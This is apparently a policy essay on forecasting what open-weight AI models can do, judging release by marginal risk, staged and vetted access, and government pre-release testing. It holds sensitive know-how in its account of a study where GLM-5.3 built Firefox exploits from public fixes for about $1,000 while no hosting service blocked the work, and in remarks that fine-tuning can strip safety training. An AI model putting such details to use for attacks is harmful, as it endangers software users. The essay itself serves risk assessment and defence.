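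The formulas do not give a date, because a forecaster must also know when a model with a given S will arrive. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests six ways of filling this gap against the past scores of 38 models. Predicting general ability from the release date, and then the benchmark score from general ability, gave a typical error of about 8 percentage points for frontier models, compared with about 12 points for predicting the score directly from compute. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because few frontier models were available to check.

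The 2025 work's own forecasts replaced S with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The ratings did slightly worse than S in the checks, but both ratings and release dates are public even for closed models, so the two-step method no longer needed compute figures or anyone's weights.

A study by Pimpale and colleagues also showed how much a forecast depends on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of a set of programming tasks with the simple software they used, and 62% with the best public software. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with simple software and 87% with the best. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because they had not included gains from giving models more computing time.

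Kimi K3 was far less skilled at building exploits in July's tests than a curve fitted to general scores would have predicted, which shows that a few numbers do not always describe a model well. Public benchmarks also understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two according to *how far behind are open models*. A curve fitted mostly to open models may therefore underestimate what a closed model with the same public scores can do.

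### Bringing out an ability early

Forecasting a skill by fitting a curve to existing models' scores is difficult when every model does no better than chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and used this to predict when stronger models would have the skill without fine-tuning.

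They measured a model's strength by its pre-training loss, L, which is its average error at predicting text. Lower is better. They described performance on a task as

performance = B + A × max(E − L, 0).

While a model's loss is above a certain threshold, it does no better than guessing. Once loss drops below the threshold, performance rises as loss falls further. Fine-tuning raises the threshold, so a weaker model can do better than guessing, and more fine-tuning data raises it further. The researchers measured this effect with different amounts of data, fitted a curve, and extended it down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt.

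For example, suppose a skill appears at a loss of 2.1 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and at 1.9 after 1,000. If each further tenfold cut in data lowers that loss by another 0.2, the skill should appear at 1.5 with ten examples. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.7 would then know roughly how far off the skill was.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a set of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, using versions saved at intervals during training. On each of four tests, covering exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and grammar, they predicted the point of emergence to within 0.1 on the loss scale. In the best cases, they used only models trained with up to a quarter of the compute at which the skill appeared unaided.

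Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a fourfold increase takes a little over ten months. If better training methods also make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the warning falls to about six months. That would still help a government prepare for a new ability, though it is the best case from four ordinary benchmarks.

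Outsiders need weights to forecast capabilities this way, because they have to fine-tune the model and measure its loss. They also need several models of different strength, preferably versions saved during training, which few developers of frontier open-weight models publish. The smallest useful training sets often had a few hundred examples, so to predict a weapons-related ability, an evaluator would have to write or collect hundreds of dangerous examples and keep them secure.

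*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the method's fourfold range as a limitation and says it is unclear whether fine-tuning unlocks an ability the model already has or speeds up its development. For an open-weight model, the present risk is the same either way, because a user could run the same fine-tuning. One experiment would therefore give an evaluator both a forecast and an estimate of present danger. No one appears to have replicated the method on a frontier-scale model or for a dangerous ability.

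### Testing a model against real software

Software projects often put a security fix in their public code before users receive the update. An attacker who recognises the fix can work out the flaw from it and exploit it in the meantime. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study of whether Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could do this against the Firefox browser without expert help.

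The researchers built an offline copy of the conditions an unsophisticated hacker would face. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave the model the Firefox version, a few simple tools and whatever information was public by the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work alone. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could take a file from any visitor's computer.

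GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took about 12. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, mostly on preparation and early tests, so $1,000 is the cost of another attack once someone has done that work.

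The six successes are weaker evidence than they seem because versions released a few weeks apart share most of their code, and every attack on the most recent versions also used a second, unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that the model found that flaw again in each attempt. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from attacks that use better instructions or stronger models.

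Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on three tests of hacking skill, but no cost per attack and no result against the current version of a program in everyday use. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could not have worked out from a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench that an attack would cost $1,000 and take less time than its own updates. The study also found that no company hosting the model, including Z.AI, blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say their work was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack.

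People had already seen the same kind of danger in a closed model. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and complete attacks from 8 of 21 Windows fixes without seeing the source code. These success rates can't be compared with GLM-5.3's, because GLM-5.3 could choose whichever fix looked easiest. Epoch AI's study also showed that the ability was now available to anyone, and at what price.

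The researchers paid for GLM-5.3 through hosted services, so they did not need to download it. Open weights helped them indirectly by letting several companies offer the model, so no single company could stop the study by closing an account. The same experiment on Claude would probably have needed Anthropic's permission because of the company's filters.

CAISI filled a more basic gap when it tested the earlier GLM-5.2, because Z.AI had reported no results on cyber benchmarks for that model.

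### Finding abilities that ordinary tests miss

Evaluators usually give a model one or a few attempts at each task, so they can miss something it does only rarely. In a position paper, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that some large gains from post-training come from abilities the model already had in this rare form. When training keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

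old probability × exp(R / β),

where R is the reward for the answer and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour.

Suppose a model solves a task in 0.5% of attempts, and training gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The success rate rises to about 9% if 1/β is 3, 43% if it is 5, and 85% if it is 7. An evaluator who gave the original model one attempt at each of 40 such tasks would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly when someone trained the model further, as happened with GLM-5.3, although nobody has shown that this is why it happened there.

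Anyone with enough money can look for rare successes by repeating a test, with or without the weights. With the weights, an evaluator can also calculate the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer, however small. This works well for short answers, but a long hacking task has so many possible solutions that the probability of any one of them is a poor measure of the model's chance of success.

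Experiments on small models provide the most direct recent evidence that researchers can see an ability inside a model before it shows up in tests. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a rule for predicting when in training an ability will appear by monitoring for an internal mechanism that the ability depends on. The researchers fixed the rule, then tested it on two new set-ups. The predicted range contained the true time in 10 of 10 training runs on one and 9 of 10 on the other, with no false alarms. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 training steps of warning.

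The researchers then designed a test to make their rule fail, using a language in which the early mechanism was useful for another reason. Checking only for the mechanism gave a false alarm in all ten runs where they had prevented the ability from developing. A stricter rule, which also checked how the parts of the mechanism worked together, gave no false alarms. So even in a small model, an internal warning sign can mislead people who don't understand why it is there.

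Nobody has identified comparable mechanisms for designing a virus or attacking a company's network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes linking a model's small-scale mechanisms to its larger-scale behaviour as a long-term hope. Casper and colleagues say a practical theory that predicts new abilities in leading models "remains elusive". The method also requires watching the model during training. Someone who downloads the finished weights sees only the last stage, so for now the developer is much better placed to use it.

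### Knowledge that comes after release

Epoch AI published the Firefox study on 29 October, about two months after Z.AI was due to publish the weights. Nobody could have withdrawn the model by then, whatever the study found. Attackers had been able to run the same experiment throughout those two months.

The findings were still useful to defenders. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the Firefox version of 27 October. They also advised software projects to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to release updates faster. Firefox and Chrome had already moved to weekly updates. KIberblick reports that the researchers worried most about router software and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. Manufacturers can use this forecast of where similar attacks could do the most damage, even if no AI model is recalled.

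Part of the delay was also avoidable. Because the study used only hosted services, testers could do similar work while a developer still withholds the weights. A two-week hold like the one for GLM-5.3 is long enough for seven consecutive 48-hour attempts, and more if testers run them in parallel. Preparation takes longer, so testers would need to build the test environment before the model arrived. Research that requires fine-tuning or internal access could not start this early unless the developer gave the weights to selected researchers first.

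### Models behind the frontier

Open-weight models may be of little help in forecasting the next jump in capabilities because they trail the best closed models. Lee and Barry estimate that the best open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind in cyber ability. If Snell and colleagues' method worked at its full range on a model seven months behind, its ten months of warning would extend only about three months past the current frontier. Assuming the faster growth in effective compute, the warning would be six months, about a month short of the frontier.

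The jump in April 2026 fits this pessimistic view. It occurred first in closed models, and forecasts based on earlier scores missed it. No study of an open-weight model appears to have predicted it either.

Outsiders had a better chance of forecasting GLM-5.3's capabilities because it used the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public for 59 days when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. An outside group could have fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on harmless exploit-building exercises and measured how quickly it improved. That might have shown, before the announcement, that the base model could support much more hacking ability than GLM-5.2 had. The group would have needed a lot of computing power because the model is very large, and it might have underestimated the effect of Z.AI's larger training effort. Still, when a developer improves an existing base model, outsiders with the weights have a realistic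 chance of forecasting the next release.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that closed developers frequently adopt techniques first developed on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as a release that allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. A forecasting method that outsiders developed on R1 could help a closed developer with its next model, if the developer used it and acted on the result.

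### Vetted access to closed models

A developer can let chosen outsiders study a frontier model without publishing its weights. Mozilla had this kind of access, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how AI-generated reports of flaws changed dramatically in a few months. Mozilla attributed the change both to more capable models and to its staff becoming much better at directing them and filtering the results. It released some detailed bug reports earlier than usual because other software projects needed the information. Mozilla had this experience months before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

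The best argument against relying on open release for forecasting is that the first warning of the April jump came from a closed model, and that a defender who could use that model learned more than one who waited for an open-weight copy.

Mozilla only used the model, though, without retraining it or studying its internals. Tse and colleagues note that some research of this kind needs direct access to the weights. A closed developer could allow such research on its own machines, and could even let researchers fine-tune versions saved during training. That would be better for forecasting than most open-weight releases, which contain only the finished model. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of what researchers learn from each kind of access.

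Developers of closed models also decide who gets access and for how long. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at building exploits. The rules make sense for security, but they leave most researchers testing models weaker than the frontier. Access can also end suddenly. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A research group abroad that was halfway through a study of either model would have had to stop, but it could have continued a study of GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

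Rivals also have unequal access to each other's models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic did not need Z.AI's consent to test GLM-5.3 and publish unflattering results about its safeguards. Z.AI could not do the same with Mythos Preview. Competitors have an interest in finding fault, which is a reason both to check their work and to expect them to search thoroughly.

Closed developers publish some alarming findings about their own models, as Anthropic did with the Firefox and Windows fixes, but they also control some of what outside reviewers publish, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with METR. These limits may protect trade secrets or keep dangerous details from attackers, but outsiders cannot tell how much the withheld evidence would change a forecast.

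Vetted access could replace most of what open weights offer forecasters if it let outsiders fine-tune the model, study saved versions from training, and publish without the developer's approval. Permission to publish may be the hardest to obtain, because some evidence that would help outsiders forecast would also help competitors catch up.

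## How developers decide to release when others already have

When a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, other companies have often already published models that are nearly as good. Many developers therefore consider marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from existing models and tools. This is reasonable for a single release, but over a long series, models can reach a dangerous level even though each release adds too little risk for its developer to raise an alarm.

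### The case for marginal risk

Suppose anyone can already download a model that gives good advice on growing a virus. If another developer withholds a model that is equally good, and no cheaper or easier to modify, that does not hinder an attacker, but it does deprive hospitals and researchers who wanted the new model. The best argument for judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available, is that this focuses on what the developer's decision can change. It also requires people who call a release dangerous to explain what someone could do with it that they could not do with a textbook, a search engine or last year's model.

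Tse and colleagues accept this argument, writing that a model adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But they note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with existing ones.

When a similar model is already available, releasing another adds less risk, but it also adds less benefit for hospitals and researchers. A developer who counts all the benefits of openness but only the marginal risk will release models too readily.

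Comparing scores can also miss part of the risk that a new release adds. OpenAI points out that two models with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up. The comparison is especially doubtful when the existing model is closed, because its developer can still block users or withdraw it. An open-weight model with the same score may add considerable risk because it is available without those controls.

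### The baseline for gpt-oss

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene once the weights were public. Its conclusion depended on both the scores and the models it chose for comparison.

For the closed-weight comparison, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests. This gave a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level, the comparison also gave some evidence of how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms. By then OpenAI was treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A comparison with that model would have been easier for gpt-oss to pass and would have shown much less about its absolute danger.

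The open-weight comparison had no such link to a fixed level. OpenAI gave only gpt-oss the harmful training, so it probably erred on the side of caution, underestimating what people could already do and overestimating what gpt-oss would add. It also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests as the released version of gpt-oss without web browsing.

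For its baseline, OpenAI relied partly on earlier releases whose developers had reported no worst-case fine-tuning. One of them was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts it with Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic had warned might help people make weapons. The DeepSeek model scored higher on a general index, although that does not show that it was better at biology. Anthropic's warning did not stop DeepSeek from publishing a model of similar general ability, and less than three months later OpenAI included that model in its baseline.

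The modified gpt-oss did slightly better than that DeepSeek model in SecureBio's tests. Some of the difference came from OpenAI's extra training, but anyone using gpt-oss as the next baseline would start from a somewhat higher level. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) criticises OpenAI's approach as based on "a moving target", and adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

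### How small steps add up

Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best existing open-weight model. The test measures how often a model gives correct advice on one step of a laboratory procedure, and the best existing model scores 80%. Five developers then publish models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. The final column of the table shows how likely each model is to get ten steps right in a row, assuming that a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others.

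| Release | Score | Rise over the previous model | Rise since the start | Chance of ten correct steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 80% | – | – | 11% |
| 1 | 83% | 3 points | 3 points | 16% |
| 2 | 86% | 3 points | 6 points | 22% |
| 3 | 89% | 3 points | 9 points | 31% |
| 4 | 92% | 3 points | 12 points | 43% |
| 5 | 95% | 3 points | 15 points | 60% |

All five releases pass, although the total rise of 15 points is three times the limit. A developer who went from 80% to 95% in one release would fail. The rule also doesn't limit how fast the total grows, since developers can release more often.

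Equal increases in a score can add different amounts of danger. Each release in the table raises the score by 3 points, but the fifth raises the chance of completing the procedure by more than three times as much as the first. A developer who looked only at the score would miss this difference.

There would be no failed test to serve as an early warning. The developers would also have little reason to find out whether a score of 95% is dangerous in itself, because the rule doesn't require them to.

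Measurement error makes the problem worse. OpenAI says that some of its tests had confidence intervals several points wide, so a 3-point rise could easily look like no rise. Five developers in turn could each honestly report that their model was about as capable as the last one. OpenAI warned in its gpt-oss study that a series of releases might reach a high or critical level without any clear jump, and recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

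### Fixed thresholds and cumulative reviews

Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about successive releases, and Tse and colleagues draw on it. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which release is appropriate.

A developer could instead use a fixed threshold. If the threshold in the example were 90%, the fourth release would fail no matter how good the existing models were. A cumulative limit of 10 points above the original model would also stop the fourth release. Either rule would also give some warning, because after the third release everyone could see that another step of the usual size would break the rule.

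The cumulative limit is easier to set because it requires only an agreed starting model, not a judgement about which score is dangerous. But if several developers share the limit, those that publish first have an advantage they wouldn't have under a fixed threshold. In the example, the first three developers use 9 of the 10 points, leaving one for all the others.

Neither rule works well as a restraint once someone breaks it. If one developer publishes a model that scores 92%, withholding a second model at that level protects people much less. The threshold is still useful for warning defenders that a dangerous ability is now available, and a developer who publishes anyway can still report that its model has crossed it.

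There can also be good reasons to raise a threshold. Tse and colleagues would set it by weighing the model's abilities, where people will use it and who might misuse it against how well society can withstand harm. For example, a given level of biological knowledge may become less dangerous if companies that make synthetic DNA get better at screening orders, but a rival's release doesn't make that knowledge any safer.

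### Zones and tiers

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model in full, provided the risk would be broadly acceptable even if others removed its safeguards or trained it for harm. Yellow-zone models need restrictions, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers only, or a hosted service while the developer considers whether to publish the weights. A model belongs in the red zone if it crosses a set limit in an area such as biological threats or cyberattacks, and its developer should then suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone only after its weights are public, others have to limit the damage.

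The yellow zone is the main reason these authors want a lower danger threshold for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can often manage a yellow-zone risk by checking customers' identities, filtering requests and monitoring use. None of these controls applies to downloaded weights. Safety training stays with the model, but Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it.

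The framework also has a moving baseline. It calls for the most intensive testing when an open-weight model exceeds the best closed models, standard testing when it matches them, and simplified testing when it is well below them. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 150 in October 2025 to 169 a year later. A model 15 points below the frontier in October 2026 would have scored 154, higher than any public model a year earlier. If developers counted that as "well below", a model that would have called for the most intensive testing in 2025 could get only simplified testing in 2026. The red-zone limits do not rise with the frontier, so developers should apply them first.

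*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access that would leave most models fully open, and it does not call for withdrawing existing ones. Only verified researchers could download a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them its weights. The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

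One proposal is for government AI safety institutes to take the lead in setting thresholds, which would make it harder for a developer to adjust a limit to suit its own next release. Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, by contrast, developers make most of the judgements themselves. If an access tier allows downloads, one careless member could make the model public by leaking a copy.

Casper and colleagues discuss several technical ways to offer something between a hosted service and a full release:

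- A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this is for large models.
- A developer could tie the model to approved, secure hardware, but few users may have it.
- A developer could publish the model in encrypted form and control which inputs it accepts. Current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, which makes them more than a thousand times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

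### What GPT-2's staged release taught

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a well-known precedent for staged release. In February the company announced the text generator, which had 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

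OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse and work with outside researchers. In November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers had found that people often considered the model's text credible and that extremist groups could fine-tune it for propaganda.

This evidence was weaker than it might appear because each stage involved a different, smaller model. Months without known incidents after the August release did not show what people would do with the full version. OpenAI also couldn't see what people did with the models on private computers. When Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in 2026, its partners tested the same model whose weights it was about to publish, so their findings were more directly relevant, but they had far less time.

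Two recent computer science graduates published their own version of the full GPT-2 in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI did. After that, OpenAI could no longer keep such a model from the public by withholding its own. OpenAI's delay had still given researchers about six months to study the risks before anyone released a comparable model. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

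### When a rival's release changes the rules

Several frontier developers have safety policies that take their rivals' behaviour into account. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Companies revise these policies often, so each clause below comes from a particular version and may not match the current one.

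In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

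The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues quote had a similar provision. If competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements on the grounds that its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In a later third version of the policy, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and it publicly explained its reasons at length.

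Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Version 2.0 had no such provision. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario.

These clauses would affect early warning differently. If OpenAI followed its own conditions, outsiders would learn that it had examined a rival's system and found a serious change in the danger. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the overall risk would also give the public some notice. Meta's wording could reduce early warning, because once one company has released a model that enables an attack, a second model with the same ability would not uniquely enable it, and the threshold may never apply to that second model.

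An open-weight release could trigger OpenAI's clause fairly easily, because users can remove the model's safeguards and OpenAI could reasonably decide that those safeguards are not comparable to the ones on a closed service. The release could then lead to weaker safeguards on closed models too.

Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline for companies that measure themselves against it. They also report a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That disadvantage matters because a careful company that loses customers to a careless one may not have made anyone safer. But relaxing a rule also makes it easier for the next company to relax its own, so each company should include that effect when it estimates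 its marginal risk.

A clear limit on acceptable risk would show outsiders how far a company could adjust to its rivals. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a limit that outsiders could verify. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

### How many releases come with published tests

Developers can measure marginal risk properly only if they know what existing models can do. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the criteria the paper proposes for evaluating such models, and most met none.

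The share with any published dangerous-capability evaluation may be higher than 3%, because a developer could publish one and still miss some of the criteria. It could also be lower than the share that met at least one criterion, if developers can meet some criteria without testing for dangerous capabilities. A count of releases with at least one published test, broken down by subject, would be useful.

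*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, a document in which the developer describes a model's abilities, limits and risks, but the cards varied widely in quality and structure. Developers with safety policies also don't always publish assessments of their models against those policies. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without publicly assessing it against the company's own framework.

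Practice may have improved since April 2026, the end of the period Paskov and colleagues reviewed. Z.AI and Moonshot have published hacking scores for newer models, but these scores do not measure what a determined attacker could get the models to do by training them further.

Without published worst-case test results for other open-weight models, a careful developer has to test its rivals' models as well as its own, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. That is expensive, and OpenAI said it did not have the capacity to give every comparison model the same worst-case training. Developers could share the cost by testing each major open-weight release once, with worst-case fine-tuning, and publishing the score as a shared baseline.

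## What governments can see, and when

Governments could run shared tests of this kind, and institutes in Britain and the United States already do part of the work. Officials also learn about new models from reports that developers are legally required to file and from companies that show them a model early. For early warning, officials most need to learn of a dangerous ability before the weights are public, while they can still ask the developer to wait or to limit access. After the weights are released, governments can only help people defend themselves.

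### Reporting by training compute

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify the general-purpose models that need the most scrutiny. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so this notice should usually arrive before release, for open-weight models as well as closed ones.

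The Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, mainly preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain its cybersecurity, even under an open licence. The law therefore treats open and closed models with systemic risk alike, but for models without systemic risk, the Commission receives less information about open-source models than about closed ones.

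The rules cover foreign developers who make a model available in the EU, including as a download, so they formally apply to Moonshot and Z.AI. But officials learn from a compute notice only that a large model is coming, not what it will be able to do. The compute threshold also misses more models with a given ability over time, as the compute needed to reach that ability falls.

Limits based on model size have become outdated even faster. A 2023 US presidential order defined models of concern partly as having tens of billions of weights. In the *Recommendations* of its 2024 report on open weights, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is too small to meet that definition, beat Llama 2 70B, which meets it, on several benchmarks. NTIA adds that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions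 of weights.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also deal with people who modify someone else's model. As a rough test, a modifier takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the original run used

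6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations,

and a modifier's limit is a third of that, or 10²⁵. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens uses

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations,

about one 17,000th of the limit. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, this fine-tuning costs about $1,000. A million dollars, the smallest budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss, would buy about 6 × 10²³ operations, still only a seventeenth of the limit.

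The one-third rule spares thousands of small developers a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor way to detect dangerous derivatives, because someone can remove safeguards or add a narrow skill with very little compute. Under the broader principle behind the rule, as Tse and colleagues describe it, a modifier becomes a provider in the law's sense when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A fine-tune that uses little compute could meet that test, and the Commission could in principle look past the compute figure. But it would have to learn of the fine-tune some other way, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to notify it.

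### When the institutes test

Officials can often test what closed-weight models can do before release. In May 2026 CAISI, the American institute, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and the companies supply versions with weaker safeguards for testing.

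The Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models have announced no such agreements with either institute. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and the institutes have mostly tested later Chinese models after release too.

| Model | First announced or offered | Weights public | Government results | Timing of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
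| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, tests in November 2025 | After the weights |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | AISI, 17 July 2026 | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Due by 27 July 2026 | AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 4 days before the due date |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Due about 28 August 2026 | CAISI, 17 September 2026 | About 20 days after |
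| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Due by 4 November 2026 | AISI, 8 December 2026 | About 34 days after |

Except for Kimi K2 Thinking, the results column gives publication dates. Officials may have known the results earlier, but defenders outside government had to wait for publication.

Kimi K3 is the exception because Moonshot offered it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. TechInformed confirms that the weights were later published. UK AISI and CAISI could test the model early, though only with some of their tests. Four days was also very little time to act on a result before the weights were due. If K3 had been as good at hacking as the leading American models, the two governments could have warned hospitals and banks, but those organisations could have done little in that time.

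Governments would have more time to test a model if developers hosted it for longer before releasing the weights. Z.AI's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 showed that a Chinese developer may agree to wait, and an institute with its test environments ready could get a useful result in two weeks. Developers who publish the weights on the first day, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking, leave no time for testing before release.

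Officials gave earlier notice in 2026 by relying on the lag between frontier and open models. On 4 June, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. The report came more than two months before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and 85 days before the model's weights were due. Nobody can tell from such a forecast which model it will be, but a hospital or a bank can start preparing without waiting for a test.

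Once weights are public, a government institute, like any other outside tester, can download and fine-tune the model without asking the developer or revealing its concerns. But by then officials have usually lost the chance to influence the release.

### The 2024 advice to monitor

American officials had expected to use the lag this way. In July 2024 NTIA advised the federal government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. It found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It said prohibiting releases would cut off the evidence the government needed to decide.

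NTIA wanted officials to list specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose leading indicators, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses. One indicator was the abilities of closed models, so NTIA recommended auditing the most capable ones and making the audits mandatory where the law allowed. Officials would also track the lag between closed and open-weight models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". They would have to impose any restriction within that time, because it might be impossible to remove an ability from open models afterwards.

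The agency also admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks. It called for criteria for which open-weight models to test before release, and for publishing the test results as far as possible.

The advice lost its political backing in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind it. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct. Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* describes a section of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The plan also has the Commerce Department study Chinese models, but to look for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence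 policy plan* (2025).

Some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended is happening anyway. CAISI compares Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, and AISI in effect measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. But no American agency appears to have published a threshold for open-weight models and the steps it would take if a model crossed it. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, officials who start designing a response only after a closed model shows a dangerous ability may well not finish before an open-weight model has it too.

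### The voluntary review of 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, comes closest to setting a threshold. It directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order specifies that this is not a licensing requirement. Because the threshold concerns hacking, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not reach it.

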